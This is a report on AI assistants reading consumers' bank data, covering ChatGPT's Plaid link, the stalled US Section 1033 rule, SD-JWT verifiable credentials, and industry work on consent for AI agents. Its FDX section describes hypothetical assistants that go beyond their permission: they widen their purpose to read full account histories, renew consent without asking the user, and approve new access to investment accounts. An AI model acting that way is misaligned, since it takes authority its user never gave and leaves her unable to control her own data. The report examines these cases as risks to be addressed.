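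After the sync, the user sees a dashboard of investments, spending, subscriptions and upcoming bills. ChatGPT's access is read-only and does not include full account numbers. It does not use the connected accounts in temporary chats, which leave no history. The user's general ChatGPT training setting also applies to conversations about the accounts, so if she lets OpenAI train on her chats, that includes chats that contain her balances.

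Bank APIs and data aggregators spare consumers from typing in all their financial information. Dylan Lerner, an analyst at Javelin Strategy, told American Banker, in *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, that without shared account data a language model had to ask about "every dollar of the consumer's financial life". He called Plaid "a safe shortcut" to the authenticated sources these models need.

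OpenAI illustrates the difference account data makes with two answers to a user who wants to save a little more. Without access to her accounts, ChatGPT suggests picking a target, cancelling subscriptions and eating out less. With access, it lists what she spent in five categories between 1 February and 9 May and proposes limits that should save about $705 a month.

The spending totals don't support that figure. She spent about $1,620 on dining in those 14 weeks, or roughly $500 a month, so the proposed cap of $450 would save her $50, but ChatGPT counts $200. The same calculation gives savings of about $90 for shopping and $50 for transport, where ChatGPT counts $200 and $150. With groceries and subscriptions added, the plan would save about $290 a month. The example comes from a launch announcement, and OpenAI may have edited it, so it is weak evidence about typical answers. But better bank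 data could not have prevented this error, because the mistake is in the arithmetic done on the data.

The sample answer also gives a salary of $110,000 without a source. Bank records usually show pay after tax, so the user may have supplied the figure, or ChatGPT may have estimated it from her deposits. The feature is designed to draw on both synced bank data and Financial memories, which are facts the user has stated, such as the debt to her parents. An answer that combines them is reliable only if the user can tell the source of each part.

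The two kinds are also deleted separately. Disconnecting a bank starts OpenAI's 30-day deletion of the synced data, but the memories have their own delete control on the Finances page. If a user only disconnects her bank, the assistant could therefore keep the figures she supplied herself, along with any old balances it quoted to her in a chat, after the bank's data is gone.

This will matter more if ChatGPT begins to act on the data. OpenAI plans to work with Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, so that a user could get a credit card recommendation, see her odds of approval and then apply. Card and loan applications often ask about other debts, and the loan from her parents would be recorded only in ChatGPT's memories. Lerner asked more broadly about the launch, "What data will the AI model see, retain and consume?" American Banker asked OpenAI how it stores and secures the data,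 but OpenAI did not respond before publication.

### Other assistants, and a bank that connects directly

Perplexity, which makes an AI search assistant, had announced its own link to Plaid earlier in 2026, Thurrott reported. Users can connect their bank accounts and ask for financial insights, much as in ChatGPT. A second assistant could quickly offer nearly the same service because neither company had to negotiate with thousands of banks, which supports the case for aggregators. But because both assistants rely on Plaid, a fault there could affect both at once.

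First Internet Bank, an American online bank, built its own MCP server instead of using an aggregator. According to the bank's *How AI Can Help You Understand Your Finances*, customers can connect their accounts to ChatGPT or Claude without giving either assistant their banking password.

| | ChatGPT through Plaid | First Internet Bank's MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | More than 12,000 institutions | This bank's accounts only |
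| Route | Bank to Plaid to OpenAI | Bank to assistant |
| Data | Balances, transactions, investments, debts | Whichever the customer selects of balances, transactions, spending and deposits |
| Who can use it | US subscribers to ChatGPT Plus and Pro | Customers with ChatGPT Pro, Business or Enterprise, or Claude Pro, Max, Team or Enterprise |
| Can the assistant move money? | No | No |
| Where to end access | ChatGPT or Plaid Portal | The permissions for the connection |

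A direct connection to a bank gives the assistant better reason to trust the figures, because they come from the institution that keeps the account, without an aggregator's labels. The customer can also share deposits while withholding spending. But the connection covers only one bank. A customer with a card elsewhere and a pension at a third company could share those accounts directly only if each company also built a server. Aggregators solved this problem for apps. Once a figure reaches the assistant, the bank has no more control over it than Plaid does.

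### The American rule and its limits on use

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to the information that a financial company holds about their accounts. The CFPB did not finalise a rule implementing this right until October 2024. The rule requires banks to supply transactions, costs and usage data in a standard machine-readable form to consumers and the third parties they authorise. Banks cannot meet this requirement by letting companies scrape the data. The rule covers credit cards and Regulation E accounts, which are mostly current and savings accounts, but not investments or mortgages, so it would guarantee only part of what ChatGPT can read through Plaid.

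A third party must first show the consumer a disclosure and get her signed consent. According to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, the disclosure must list the categories of data, the expected duration and how to revoke consent. If an aggregator takes part, the disclosure must name it and describe its role.

The CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations* then limits what the company may do with the data. The company may collect, use and keep only what is reasonably necessary for the product she asked for, which does not include targeted advertising, cross-selling or selling the data. Collection can last at most a year unless she authorises it again. Revoking consent must be as easy as giving it, and if she revokes it, the company must notify the bank, the aggregator and anyone else to whom it gave the data. Once consent is revoked or expires, the company must stop using and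 keeping old data unless it is still needed for the product she asked for.

Two of these provisions would settle, or at least narrow, questions about AI that India's rules leave open. If a budgeting app sends transactions to another company's model, it is providing data to another third party, and the rule requires a contract that binds the second company to most of the same duties. The rule also allows uses that are reasonably necessary to "improve the product or service the consumer requested", but it does not say whether training an AI model on her transactions counts as improvement. An AI company could argue that it does. A critic would reply that the product she requested was a budget and that a general model serves everybody.

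### How the rule stalled

Banking groups sued on the day the CFPB finalised the rule. After the change of administration, the agency stopped defending it. According to *On Reconsideration*, an account by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the CFPB asked the court in May 2025 to throw out the rule, then in July asked for a pause so that it could rewrite it. In August the agency published questions for the rewrite.

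On 29 October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finished reconsidering it. The agency was seeking comment on the same issues the banks had complained about, according to the court's *Order Granting Injunction* (2025). The judge also delayed the compliance dates, as Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025) reports. The first deadline, 1 April 2026 for the largest banks, therefore passed without effect.

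The CFPB first planned to change the rule quickly through an interim version, but by January 2026 it had returned to the ordinary public-comment process, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). In March an appeals court paused the appeals against the injunction to wait for the new text. On 6 August the CFPB sent its proposal to the White House office that reviews major regulations. Most of the duties on banks and third parties will probably survive in some form, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), although the agency has reopened the questions of who may request data and whether banks may charge for it.

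The proposal was still under review in October and its contents were not public, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing software to banks. The usual 90-day review period ended in early November, but reviews can take longer. After the review, the agency has to publish the proposal and take comments, typically for 60 days, before it can write a final rule. A binding federal rule is therefore unlikely before well into 2027.

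States may act first. Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that state attorneys general could try to enforce the existing rule, because the injunction binds only the CFPB. That argument looks weak while the compliance dates are on hold, since no bank has missed one. Two matching bills in New York would create a state version of the rule that covers all consumer financial products and small-business accounts, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. As of October, both were in committee.

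For now, most of the protections in this chain are company policies and contract terms. Section 1033 does not currently require OpenAI to delete data within 30 days or to ask users for new consent each year. OpenAI adopted the 30-day deletion period voluntarily and has not announced a yearly consent request.

### Who counts as the consumer

The part of the Dodd-Frank Act that matters most for AI is its definition of a consumer as "an individual or an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of ...". Congress chose these words in 2010 with people and companies in mind. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent owes its principal duties of care, loyalty, good faith and confidentiality, and software cannot owe duties. The legal question is therefore whether the company that runs the software counts as the consumer's agent or representative.

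The 2024 rule gives data access to any third party that follows its consent procedure and accepts its limits. On that reading, OpenAI could demand a user's data from her bank on the same terms as a budgeting app, even though a language model would read the data.

The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) reopens the question of who counts as a "representative" by asking whether the term covers only those with fiduciary duties, meaning a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. The notice does not mention AI, but that reading would directly affect AI companies. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is no replacement for professional financial advice, which falls well short of accepting a duty of loyalty. A lender's loan agent, such as those Sierra supplies, would find it even harder to qualify, because it works for the lender, and the lender profits from charging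 the borrower more. Companies like these could still get data under a contract with the bank or an aggregator, but they would have no right to demand it. The CFPB also asks how far this reading would limit people's ability to transfer their data and fintech companies' ability to compete with banks.

The agency also asks what it costs a bank to confirm that a consumer authorised whoever is asking for her data. The bank can look at a document for a human trustee, but for an assistant that fetches data every day through a refresh token, the evidence is a consent screen that the consumer may have clicked months earlier.

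Banks go further and argue that the law requires them to share data only with the consumer, not with "third-party middlemen", according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. Moore & Van Allen's *CFPB Enjoined from Enforcing Personal Financial Data Rights Rule 1033*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Kentucky court found the banks would probably win their claim that the CFPB had no authority to require access for third parties, and that the CFPB agreed with the banks.

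If that view prevails, a consumer could still download six months of her own transactions and upload the file to any assistant. But an unsigned upload is only a user-asserted fact, so the law would guarantee her a copy of the bank's data but not a way for her assistant to verify it. The bank and the companies in between would have to agree to provide that.

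## The case for signed credentials held by the user

If banks signed the transaction files that their customers download, an assistant could check the signature on an uploaded file, and it wouldn't matter who had handled the file in between. Advocates of verifiable credentials want banks, employers and governments to sign facts about people in this way and give each person their own signed facts. The person keeps them, usually in a phone app called a wallet, and shows an agent only the facts it needs.

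The issuer signs a credential, the holder keeps it, and the verifier checks it. In the loan example, the employer issues a salary statement, the borrower holds it, and the lender verifies it before its agent uses the figure.

### Why leave out the live connection

Much of the case for signed credentials held by the user rests on limiting what an intermediary learns about her. When one company's login opens many websites, each site asks that company to vouch for her, so the company ends up with a record of every site where she uses that login. *A reference architecture for direct presentation credential flows* (Johansson, Zundel and Cappalli, 2025), a working draft for the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), addresses this by proposing that she present credentials directly to each site.

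Consent-based data-sharing services also learn who requests a person's data. An Indian Account Aggregator cannot read a borrower's transactions, but it can see which lender requested them from which bank, and when. Plaid and DigiLocker can see who made the request and also handle the data. If the borrower instead holds a salary statement signed by her employer, she can later show it to a lender without the employer having to know.

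Checking a credential also gives a lender no ongoing access to the user's data. The lender gets one statement, true as of one date, whereas a company with a refresh token can keep fetching data. In *Human-Centric Digital Identity Overview & State of Play*, a 2026 slide deck from the OpenID Foundation, Hodges uses the slogan "no phone home" for this and adds that a verifier can work offline. The foundation writes protocols for issuing and presenting credentials, so it has a stake in their success.

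Signed credentials held by the user suit facts that an agent needs once, such as an age, a degree or an income on a certain day. They work much less well for a budgeting assistant, which would have to ask for a newly signed file every morning to see the previous day's spending.

### What the issuer signs

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, drafted the general design in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024). The design became a full standard in May 2025. Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* covers it and six other W3C specifications. A credential identifies its issuer, subject and type, lists claims about the subject, and carries the issuer's signature. In Hodges's example, a transport ministry issues Alice a mobile driving licence with her date of birth, licence class and expiry date.

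An ordinary signature covers the exact text, so it would fail if Alice deleted her date of birth before showing her licence to a car-hire firm. Selective disclosure, which means showing some facts in a credential while hiding the rest, therefore needs another step. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines the method used by SD-JWT, a common credential format. SD-JWT is an IETF standard that extends JSON Web Tokens, a type of signed text that websites already use for logins.

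SD-JWT relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, but nobody can feasibly recover an unknown text from its digest. For each fact *i* the holder may want to hide, the issuer does the following.

1. It picks a long random string, the salt *sᵢ*.
2. It writes a record *Dᵢ* = (*sᵢ*, name of the fact, value of the fact), known as a disclosure.
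3. It computes the digest *hᵢ* = SHA-256(*Dᵢ*), where SHA-256 is a standard hash function.

The issuer then signs a document that contains the digests in shuffled order but not the facts, and sends it to the borrower with all the disclosures. To reveal one fact, she passes on the signed document and only the disclosure for that fact. The verifier hashes the disclosure and looks for the result among the signed digests. If the borrower changed 52,000 to 60,000 in her salary disclosure, the new digest would match nothing in the document.

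Without the salt, the digests would hide very little. A century contains about 36,500 possible birth dates, so a verifier could hash them all and find the match. A yes-or-no fact would take at most two guesses. Fett and colleagues recommend a salt with at least 128 random bits, which makes guessing infeasible, and require a fresh salt for each fact so that revealing one fact doesn't expose another.

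### Proving "over 18" without a birth date

Fett and colleagues give the example of an identity credential for a fictional German citizen, Erika Mustermann, born on 12 August 1963. The issuer puts her birth date in one disclosure. It also signs separate answers, each with its own salt, to whether she is at least 12, 14, 16, 18, 21 and 65.

To prove that Erika is an adult, her wallet sends the signed document with the disclosure for "18", which contains a salt, the label 18 and the value *true*. It also sends the disclosure that holds the six age digests, which the verifier needs to connect the answer to the signed document. In the published example, she also reveals her nationality.

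| Part of the credential | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Over 18 | True |
| Nationality | German |
| Birth date, name, address, sex, place of birth | Digests only |
| Over 12, 14, 16, 21 and 65 | Digests only |
| Issuer, type of credential, signing date, expiry date | Plain text, always |
| Erika's public key | Plain text, always |

The proof works only because the issuer answered the question in advance. The issuer signed no answer for 19, so a service with that minimum age would have to accept "over 21" or ask for the birth date. If the borrower's employer signed only a monthly salary of 60,000 rupees, she cannot use SD-JWT to prove that she earns more than 50,000 without showing the exact figure. Hodges lists zero-knowledge proofs, a more advanced kind of cryptography, as a way to prove this while keeping the figure hidden, but SD-JWT doesn't include them.

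If an employer signed gross and net pay as separate facts, the lender could also see whether deductions explain the gap between the 60,000 the borrower typed and the 52,000 her bank showed. The borrower could share both figures without revealing her job title or staff number.

### Proving that the credential is hers

Anyone who has a copy of a bare credential can use it. A lender that received the borrower's salary statement could present it to another lender, and so could a thief who stole it from the first lender. SD-JWT therefore has an optional feature called key binding. The borrower's wallet holds a private key, and the employer includes the matching public key in the document it signs.

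When the lender wants a bound credential, the exchange goes roughly like this.

1. The lender's software asks for particular facts and sends a nonce, a random string that it has never used before.
2. The borrower's wallet shows her the request, and she chooses what to reveal.
3. The wallet uses her private key to sign a short message with the nonce, the lender's identifier, the time, and a hash of the credential with the chosen disclosures.
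4. The lender's software checks the employer's signature, the credential's dates, the digest of every disclosure, and her signature on the short message. It also confirms that the nonce is its own.
5. If every check succeeds, the software passes the revealed facts to the lender's agent.

The nonce stops someone from replaying an old presentation, and the lender's identifier stops one lender from reusing it at another. The hash stops anyone in between from adding or removing disclosures. But the lender has to decide that it requires key binding before it looks at the presentation. If it checked her signature only when one was present, a thief could get past the check by removing the signature.

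Ordinary software should do these checks. A language model may be able to decode a disclosure and read "salary: 60,000" in it, but until a program has matched the digest to a valid signature, the figure is no more reliable than one the borrower typed. Fett and colleagues warn about verifiers that take values from disclosures without checking the hashes. An agent that accepts a credential pasted into a chat could easily make this mistake.

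### When a signed fact goes out of date

The signature on a credential stays valid after a fact it certifies has changed. Erika's sample credential expires in September 2029, and one of its six signed answers is that she is not yet 65. She turns 65 in August 2028, so for its last year the credential will contain a false answer with a valid signature. An "over 18" answer is safer because it can change only from false to true.

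A salary is among the riskier facts to put in a long-lasting credential. If a borrower loses her job in April, her March credential will still pass every check in June, while a bank connection would show that no salary arrived in May. The employer can reduce this risk by issuing a new short-lived credential each month, or by revoking the old one when she leaves.

A verifier needs a way to check whether a credential has been revoked, but asking the issuer directly would reveal whose credential is being checked. A status list mostly avoids this. The issuer publishes a long string of bits and gives each credential a position in it, and the verifier downloads the whole string and looks up the position itself. The issuer learns only that somebody fetched the list. Fett and colleagues cite this method as revealing very little to the issuer, though they add that the timing of the request could still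 be a clue. The method also works only if the employer remembers to change the bit when a credential should be revoked.

### Europe's wallet deadline

The largest deployment under way is the EU Digital Identity Wallet. eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification, requires every member state to offer at least one wallet within 24 months of the first detailed implementing rules, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information-system authority (RIA). Those rules took effect on 24 December 2024, so the deadline is 24 December 2026.

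Most EU countries will miss the deadline for the digital identity wallet. In January 2026 the identity company Signicat judged 12 of the 27 member states to be on track, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three had delivered a wallet by mid-September. In early December Gatis Ozols, the Latvian official in charge of digital transformation, said that practically no country would meet the deadline. He now expects the wallet in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

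The counts probably differ because launching an app is easier than launching a certified wallet. In early 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that no country had deployed or certified one, as Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports. The European Commission was still working on certification requirements in December. Governments also disagreed with the Commission about the technology. At a meeting in May, Germany, France, Spain and Poland were among those that saw "fundamental problems" in a draft of the rules, according to minutes that Euractiv obtained. A 2026 assessment from the Council of the EU nevertheless names the wallet as the only area of digital policy with significant progress. That rating reflects the fact that every member state has begun building wallets.

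iGrant.io, a company that sells wallet technology, tracks 37 jurisdictions in *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026). On 26 October it counted three wallets in production, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed ones. The table gives its notes on seven countries.

| Country | Wallet | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | AltID | Live or pending; proves age and identity, without the full functions of an EU wallet |
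| Italy | IT-Wallet | Live or pending; runs in the government's IO app, alongside accredited private wallets |
| Germany | d-you | Public pilot; launch planned for 2 January 2027 |
| Poland | mObywatel | Nearly 10 million users; the government has promised to add EU wallet functions by the end of 2026 |
| Sweden | Not yet named | First version due on a test platform in December 2026 |
| Norway | Digital lommebok | Public test environment; deadline of December 2027, as a non-EU country |
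| Switzerland | swiyu | Outside the EU scheme; public test version since March 2025 |

Romania has also launched an app, ROWallet, as Liang (2026), in *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, reported in September.

People can choose whether to use a wallet, but some organisations will have to accept one. According to RIA, the duty applies to providers that require electronic identification and fall into categories listed in eIDAS. According to an unofficial guide, *eIDAS 2.0 · European Digital Identity* (2026), it is expected to start in December 2027 and to cover very large online platforms and regulated sectors such as banking and telecoms, wherever they require strong authentication of the user. A European bank that lets an AI agent open accounts would presumably have to accept the wallet there too. The operator of a general-purpose assistant would have no such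 duty unless it fell into one of the categories.

Hodges counts about 43 countries outside Europe that issue verifiable credentials or plan to, and lists the United States, Japan, Britain and India among those with live systems. Hodges also described the EU as on track to launch by the end of 2026.

The contents of these wallets matter more to the borrower than their number. The Latvian wallet will hold identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records. Ozols said that it will have nothing to do with money, although Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* lists payments and banking among its future uses. A lender's agent could use such a wallet to confirm who she is, which would prevent the mix-up of two customers with the same name and postcode, but the agent would still need another source for her income.

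### Credentials and AI agents

In February 2026 the US company Indicio announced software that lets an AI travel agent check a traveller's digital passport. The traveller keeps a Digital Travel Credential in a wallet and consents to share it. The credential follows specifications from the UN's civil aviation agency. The software verifies the credential cryptographically and passes the data to the agent, which can then book flights, hotels and cars. Biometric Update's *Indicio enables AI agents to verify Digital Travel Credentials* quotes the company's chief executive, Heather Dahl, as calling this a first.

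Travel is a sensible place to begin because governments already issue passports to high standards, the facts in them change slowly, and a misspelt name on a ticket can keep a passenger off a plane. Indicio expects later uses in finance, including loan applications, and in student services.

There is little evidence that anyone uses Indicio's product. The announcement named no airline, hotel or booking site as a customer. Indicio has tested travel credentials with SITA, an aviation technology company that is also its investor, but those tests cover the credentials and border crossings and don't show travellers giving credentials to AI agents. Meanwhile, ChatGPT subscribers can already connect real bank accounts through Plaid. For now, agents use the live connections that credential advocates want to avoid, and Indicio's product is best described as available but unproven.

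An agent could also be on the other side of the exchange and present credentials for its user. Johansson and colleagues allow for this: the presenter need not be the person the credential describes, and their examples include software agents and powers of attorney. (Credentials can also identify an agent or record its permissions, as in the prototype that Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, built, but that is a separate use.)

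Letting software present credentials creates a problem of volume. In *Securing Verifiable Credentials for a world of agentic AI*, Belshaw imagines agents that send their users' qualifications to automated hiring systems. A person might apply for ten jobs in an evening, but an agent could apply for thousands, each time with a genuine degree certificate. The signature would prove the degree each time, but it would not show the employer how many applications the agent had sent.

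Belshaw suggests adding Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, a proposal for rate-limited web access. An organisation that already knows the user, such as her university, would vouch for her, and a neutral service would then grant her a limited number of requests, say ten a day to one site. Each request would count against that limit without revealing her identity. Belshaw doesn't expect wallets to support PACT soon.

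### Few issuers, and fewer that a verifier can recognise

Anyone, including the borrower, can generate a pair of keys and sign a statement that the borrower earns 60,000 rupees, and the signature will verify. The lender also needs to know that the key belongs to the borrower's employer and that the employer is a real company. The SD-JWT standard leaves the distribution of issuers' keys to others.

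The usual answer is a trust list, a register of approved issuers and their public keys. According to Hodges's deck, a verifier must check both that the signature is valid and that a trust framework authorises the issuer for that type of credential. A transport ministry on the list for driving licences should not be able to issue medical degrees. Trust lists work for passports because the number of governments is limited. A list of every employer that pays a salary would be much longer, and whoever maintained it would gain power by deciding which employers to include.

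Employers also have little reason to sign anything, since a signed payslip benefits the lender but makes work for the employer. Digital Watch's *Adoption and incentives may determine fate of EU digital wallet* cites industry observers who think large identity projects fail more often because of weak participation and unclear commercial incentives than because of bad technology. Indian banks join the Account Aggregator network partly because they also want to receive data, but a small factory has no such reason to issue salary credentials.

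### Tracking, lost phones and verifiers that ask for too much

Hiding facts doesn't make a person anonymous. Every time Erika shows the same credential, the verifier receives the same signature, digests and public key. Two shops that compare records will know they met the same person, even if one saw only her nationality and the other only that she is over 18. Digital rights groups fear that the EU wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

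Fett and colleagues suggest issuing credentials in batches as a partial remedy. Erika's wallet would get, say, fifty copies with different salts and keys and use each one once. The issuer would also have to make the signing times less precise, because an exact timestamp could link the copies. An agent that proved her age at several sites a day would use up a batch quickly.

Issuing copies in batches doesn't stop the issuer from tracking the user. The issuer signed each copy and can recognise it, so if a verifier passes on what it received, the issuer learns where she used it. Fett and colleagues accept that no design based on salted hashes can prevent this, and they note that a government issuer might have the legal power to demand such reports. The "no phone home" promise therefore depends on verifiers not sharing this data with the issuer. The issuer's name can also reveal private information.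 For example, a vaccination record issued by a drug rehabilitation centre suggests that the user was a patient there.

Signed data is also worse to leak than unsigned data, because a thief can prove that it is genuine. The standard tells verifiers not to keep credentials after checking them, even in log files, and suggests storing only the result and the facts they need, but agents often log their tools' full output. A lender's agent could follow the advice by saving "income 60,000, employer's signature checked on 3 June" and discarding the rest, but the borrower has no way to confirm that it did.

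Key binding has drawbacks for the holder. The standard recommends keeping the private key in secure hardware on the user's device, which makes it hard to copy. A user who loses her phone can't move the key to a new one, and unless she has some other arrangement, she must ask every issuer for a new credential. Someone who steals the phone and gets past its lock can answer a verifier's challenge as she would until the issuers revoke the old credentials.

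Selective disclosure in SD-JWT lets the borrower withhold any fact the issuer made optional, but it doesn't stop a lender from asking for everything and refusing to deal with her if she withholds something. Hodges describes registers of verifiers as an emerging idea. A wallet could consult one before answering a request and warn her if a firm asking for her home address has no registered reason to request it.

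That warning assumes that she is reading the screen herself. Fett and colleagues instruct the holder to obtain consent "if necessary" before releasing a fact, but the standard does not specify how. In their text, "holder" can mean a person, her software, or both. If her agent controls the wallet, it can choose the disclosures and trigger the signature by itself, and the lender will receive a presentation identical to one she had read and approved.

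## The case that today's consent does not cover AI agents

Like the wallet, bank connections and India's Account Aggregator network have difficulty distinguishing a person's approval from her software's, because they treat every approval as the act of a person who knew what she was agreeing to. Two groups think agents undermine that assumption. Standards bodies and their member banks and technology companies want to extend consent to cover what agents do. Other critics doubt that consent screens protected people even before agents arrived, so they think a better record of consent would solve little.

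### What a consent screen takes for granted

FDX, which publishes the common specification for bank APIs, set up a task force on AI agents in late 2025. In April 2026 it published a brief, *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards*, and a call for input under the same title. Whether today's consent covers AI agents matters a great deal to FDX because apps reach more than 114 million customer accounts through its standard.

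In the call for input, FDX identifies three assumptions behind current consent models: the application stays the same, it has one well-defined purpose, and the user starts each action. These hold fairly well for a budgeting app. Its developer decides in advance that it needs transaction data, and the bank's screen can tell the customer that. An AI assistant might help the same customer with her budget today, a mortgage next week and her tax return in the spring. When she gives consent, neither she nor the developer knows what the assistant will do with the data.

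In one of the brief's examples, a user lets an assistant read her current account for budgeting, then asks whether she pays too much for her insurance policies. The assistant decides it needs her full account history, including policy payments that its permission doesn't cover. The assistant changed its purpose because she asked a question, whereas a conventional app would need a new registration and a new consent screen to make such a change.

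An easy workaround is to request everything at the start, and FDX notes that apps with several uses already do this. That brings back the catch-all consent that Tiwari criticised when India's network launched. But if narrow permissions lead the official interface to reject too many requests, agents may log in with the customer's password and scrape the bank's website, where no consent limits what they read.

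How badly consent fits also depends on the agent's job. Some agents replace a script. FDX describes a company that categorises expenses and fetches transactions every night. If an agent takes over, it chooses which accounts to query, how far back to go and how to handle errors, but the bank still sees the same company and credentials. An agent with permission to read an account could also start fetching the full history every five minutes. It would then make 288 copies a day instead of one, though each request would fall within what the customer approved.

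Other agents manage the consent itself. In the brief, a consumer tells her assistant to connect her bank to an app and "keep it connected". The permission expires after twelve months, and the assistant renews it without asking her. Six months later the app wants access to her investment accounts for a new feature, and the assistant approves that too because it seems to fit her financial goals. Three years after her instruction, she has not seen another prompt. The yearly reauthorisation in the stalled American rule would be a formality if her assistant could give it.

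An agent that logs in as the customer produces no consent record. The bank may mistake the agent for her, and bot-detection systems cannot easily distinguish an assistant she chose from a thief's software. If the agent runs on her own computer, there may be no company for the bank to hold responsible. FDX (2026) reported in its summary of a July webinar that some major AI companies have policies against logging in to banks this way. Open-source tools can still do it, and banks say this traffic is growing.

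### Agreement on the problems

The call for input drew 30 written submissions totalling more than 500 pages, and FDX presented the main themes on 16 July 2026. According to its slides, *Agentic AI & Open Finance*, respondents converged on the problems but differed on the solutions. The slides list seven problems.

| Problem | What the industry has not settled |
|---|---|
| Consent for apps whose purpose shifts | How to set and change the scope, and how to stop an agent from asking for too much or inventing a purpose |
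| Keeping a person involved | When a human must decide, and how to record the authority she gave |
| Risk between companies | Who defends against prompt injection and logs what the agent does |
| Storage, revocation and training | Whether companies can delete data that has gone through a model, and whether the consumer knows it went there |
| The official interface versus scraping | How to make the official route the better one for consumers and developers |
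| Reading versus acting | Whether agents will force banks to build standard interfaces for payments and account changes |
| Agent identity | Whether a bank needs to know which agent is asking, or only which company |

The problem of storage starts with what FDX calls the third hop. A bank sends transactions to a budgeting company, and the company's agent sends them on to an outside model whose operator has no agreement with the bank. FDX contrasts this with a better design, in which the company's software asks the model only what a merchant code means and keeps the customer's transactions to itself. The company's consent screen may be the same in both cases, in which case the customer can't tell from it which design she is getting.

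Revoking access may also leave a customer's data with the agent. By the time she cancels the access token, the agent may have put six months of her transactions into a vector store, a kind of searchable memory, and drawn conclusions about her spending. FDX points out that ordinary apps also keep data after a customer disconnects. Data held by an agent is harder to find, and it is less clear whether a summary of her habits still counts as her data. FDX hasn't decided whether standards should cover deletion or leave it to contracts and regulators.

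Members disagree most visibly about whether agents need their own identity. Some think existing arrangements are enough, because the bank knows which company holds the credentials, has a contract with it or its aggregator, and can hold it responsible. They argue that agents have no standing of their own and so don't need a separate identity. Others think a signal showing which agent acted and who operates it would help everyone find out what went wrong. The dispute is partly about which agents people have in mind. The contract argument works well for ChatGPT, because OpenAI is easy to find, but badly for an assistant that runs on a consumer's laptop and uses her password, because nobody has signed a contract.

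Sean Estrada of the payments company Stripe warned the webinar that each bank might keep its own registry of trusted agents. An assistant would then have to apply to thousands of banks, and it would work for its users at some but not others.

Speakers also questioned how much authority a vague instruction gives an agent. Ankit Agarwal, chief technology officer of Skyfire, called mandates based on intent "dubious", because meanings drift over a long conversation and the consumer may understand them differently from the company that relies on them. Nate Soffio of Prove wanted systems to mark the moment when open-ended chat turns into a deliberate, authorised act. Both companies sell identity services for agents and would gain from such a step, but the distinction is useful. A borrower who tells her assistant "see what you can do about my loan" has expressed a wish, but she consents to share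 six months of transactions only when she agrees to a particular lender, purpose and period.

FDX collected ten proposed solutions, including delegation limited by purpose and time, access controls finer than OAuth's, an extra login before risky actions, clearer disclosures about AI, and duties for companies that operate agents. FDX planned to begin formal standards work in October 2026. In April it had found no outside body setting technical standards for agents that read consumers' financial data through APIs.

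Governments may give FDX's choices more force. *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that Canada had chosen FDX as the technical standards body for its open banking system. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, is at an earlier stage. According to its *Mortgages and open finance policy sprint*, the next phase of its work on data sharing will examine what infrastructure agents need before companies can deploy them safely.

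### Proving what the user delegated

Several groups have proposed signed records of an agent's authority, though mostly for payments or for dealings between companies. Mastercard and Google introduced one, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase. Verifiable Intent uses three layers of SD-JWT, the credential format with hidden facts and key binding. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), gives the example of a user who wants "a racket and some balls under $300" from one named shop.

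1. The provider of her card credential signs a statement with her email address, the last four digits of her card and her device's public key. It lasts about a year.
2. Her device signs the limits she has set, together with the agent's public key. This mandate lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent chooses the products and signs the final details with its own key. The payment network gets one record and the shop gets another, and a shared value ties the two together. They last about five minutes.

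A verifier can trace the signatures from the purchase back to the shopper's limits. If she is present to confirm the exact basket, the third layer is not needed and the agent only forwards her approval.

The chain proves that she authorised this agent within certain limits, and software can check the amount, the payee and the merchant. The product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information, so an agent that bought the wrong size of racket from the right shop for $290 could pass the checks on price and merchant. With a similar record for bank data, software could probably check which accounts an agent read, for which dates and for whom, but an instruction to use the data only for budgeting would probably be as hard to enforce as the racket's colour.

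Verifiable Intent remains a draft, covers only purchases and leaves dispute resolution to others. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a working group at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, will develop it further alongside Google's payments protocol. The alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues for open standards of this kind in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). In his view, the unresolved question is who is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

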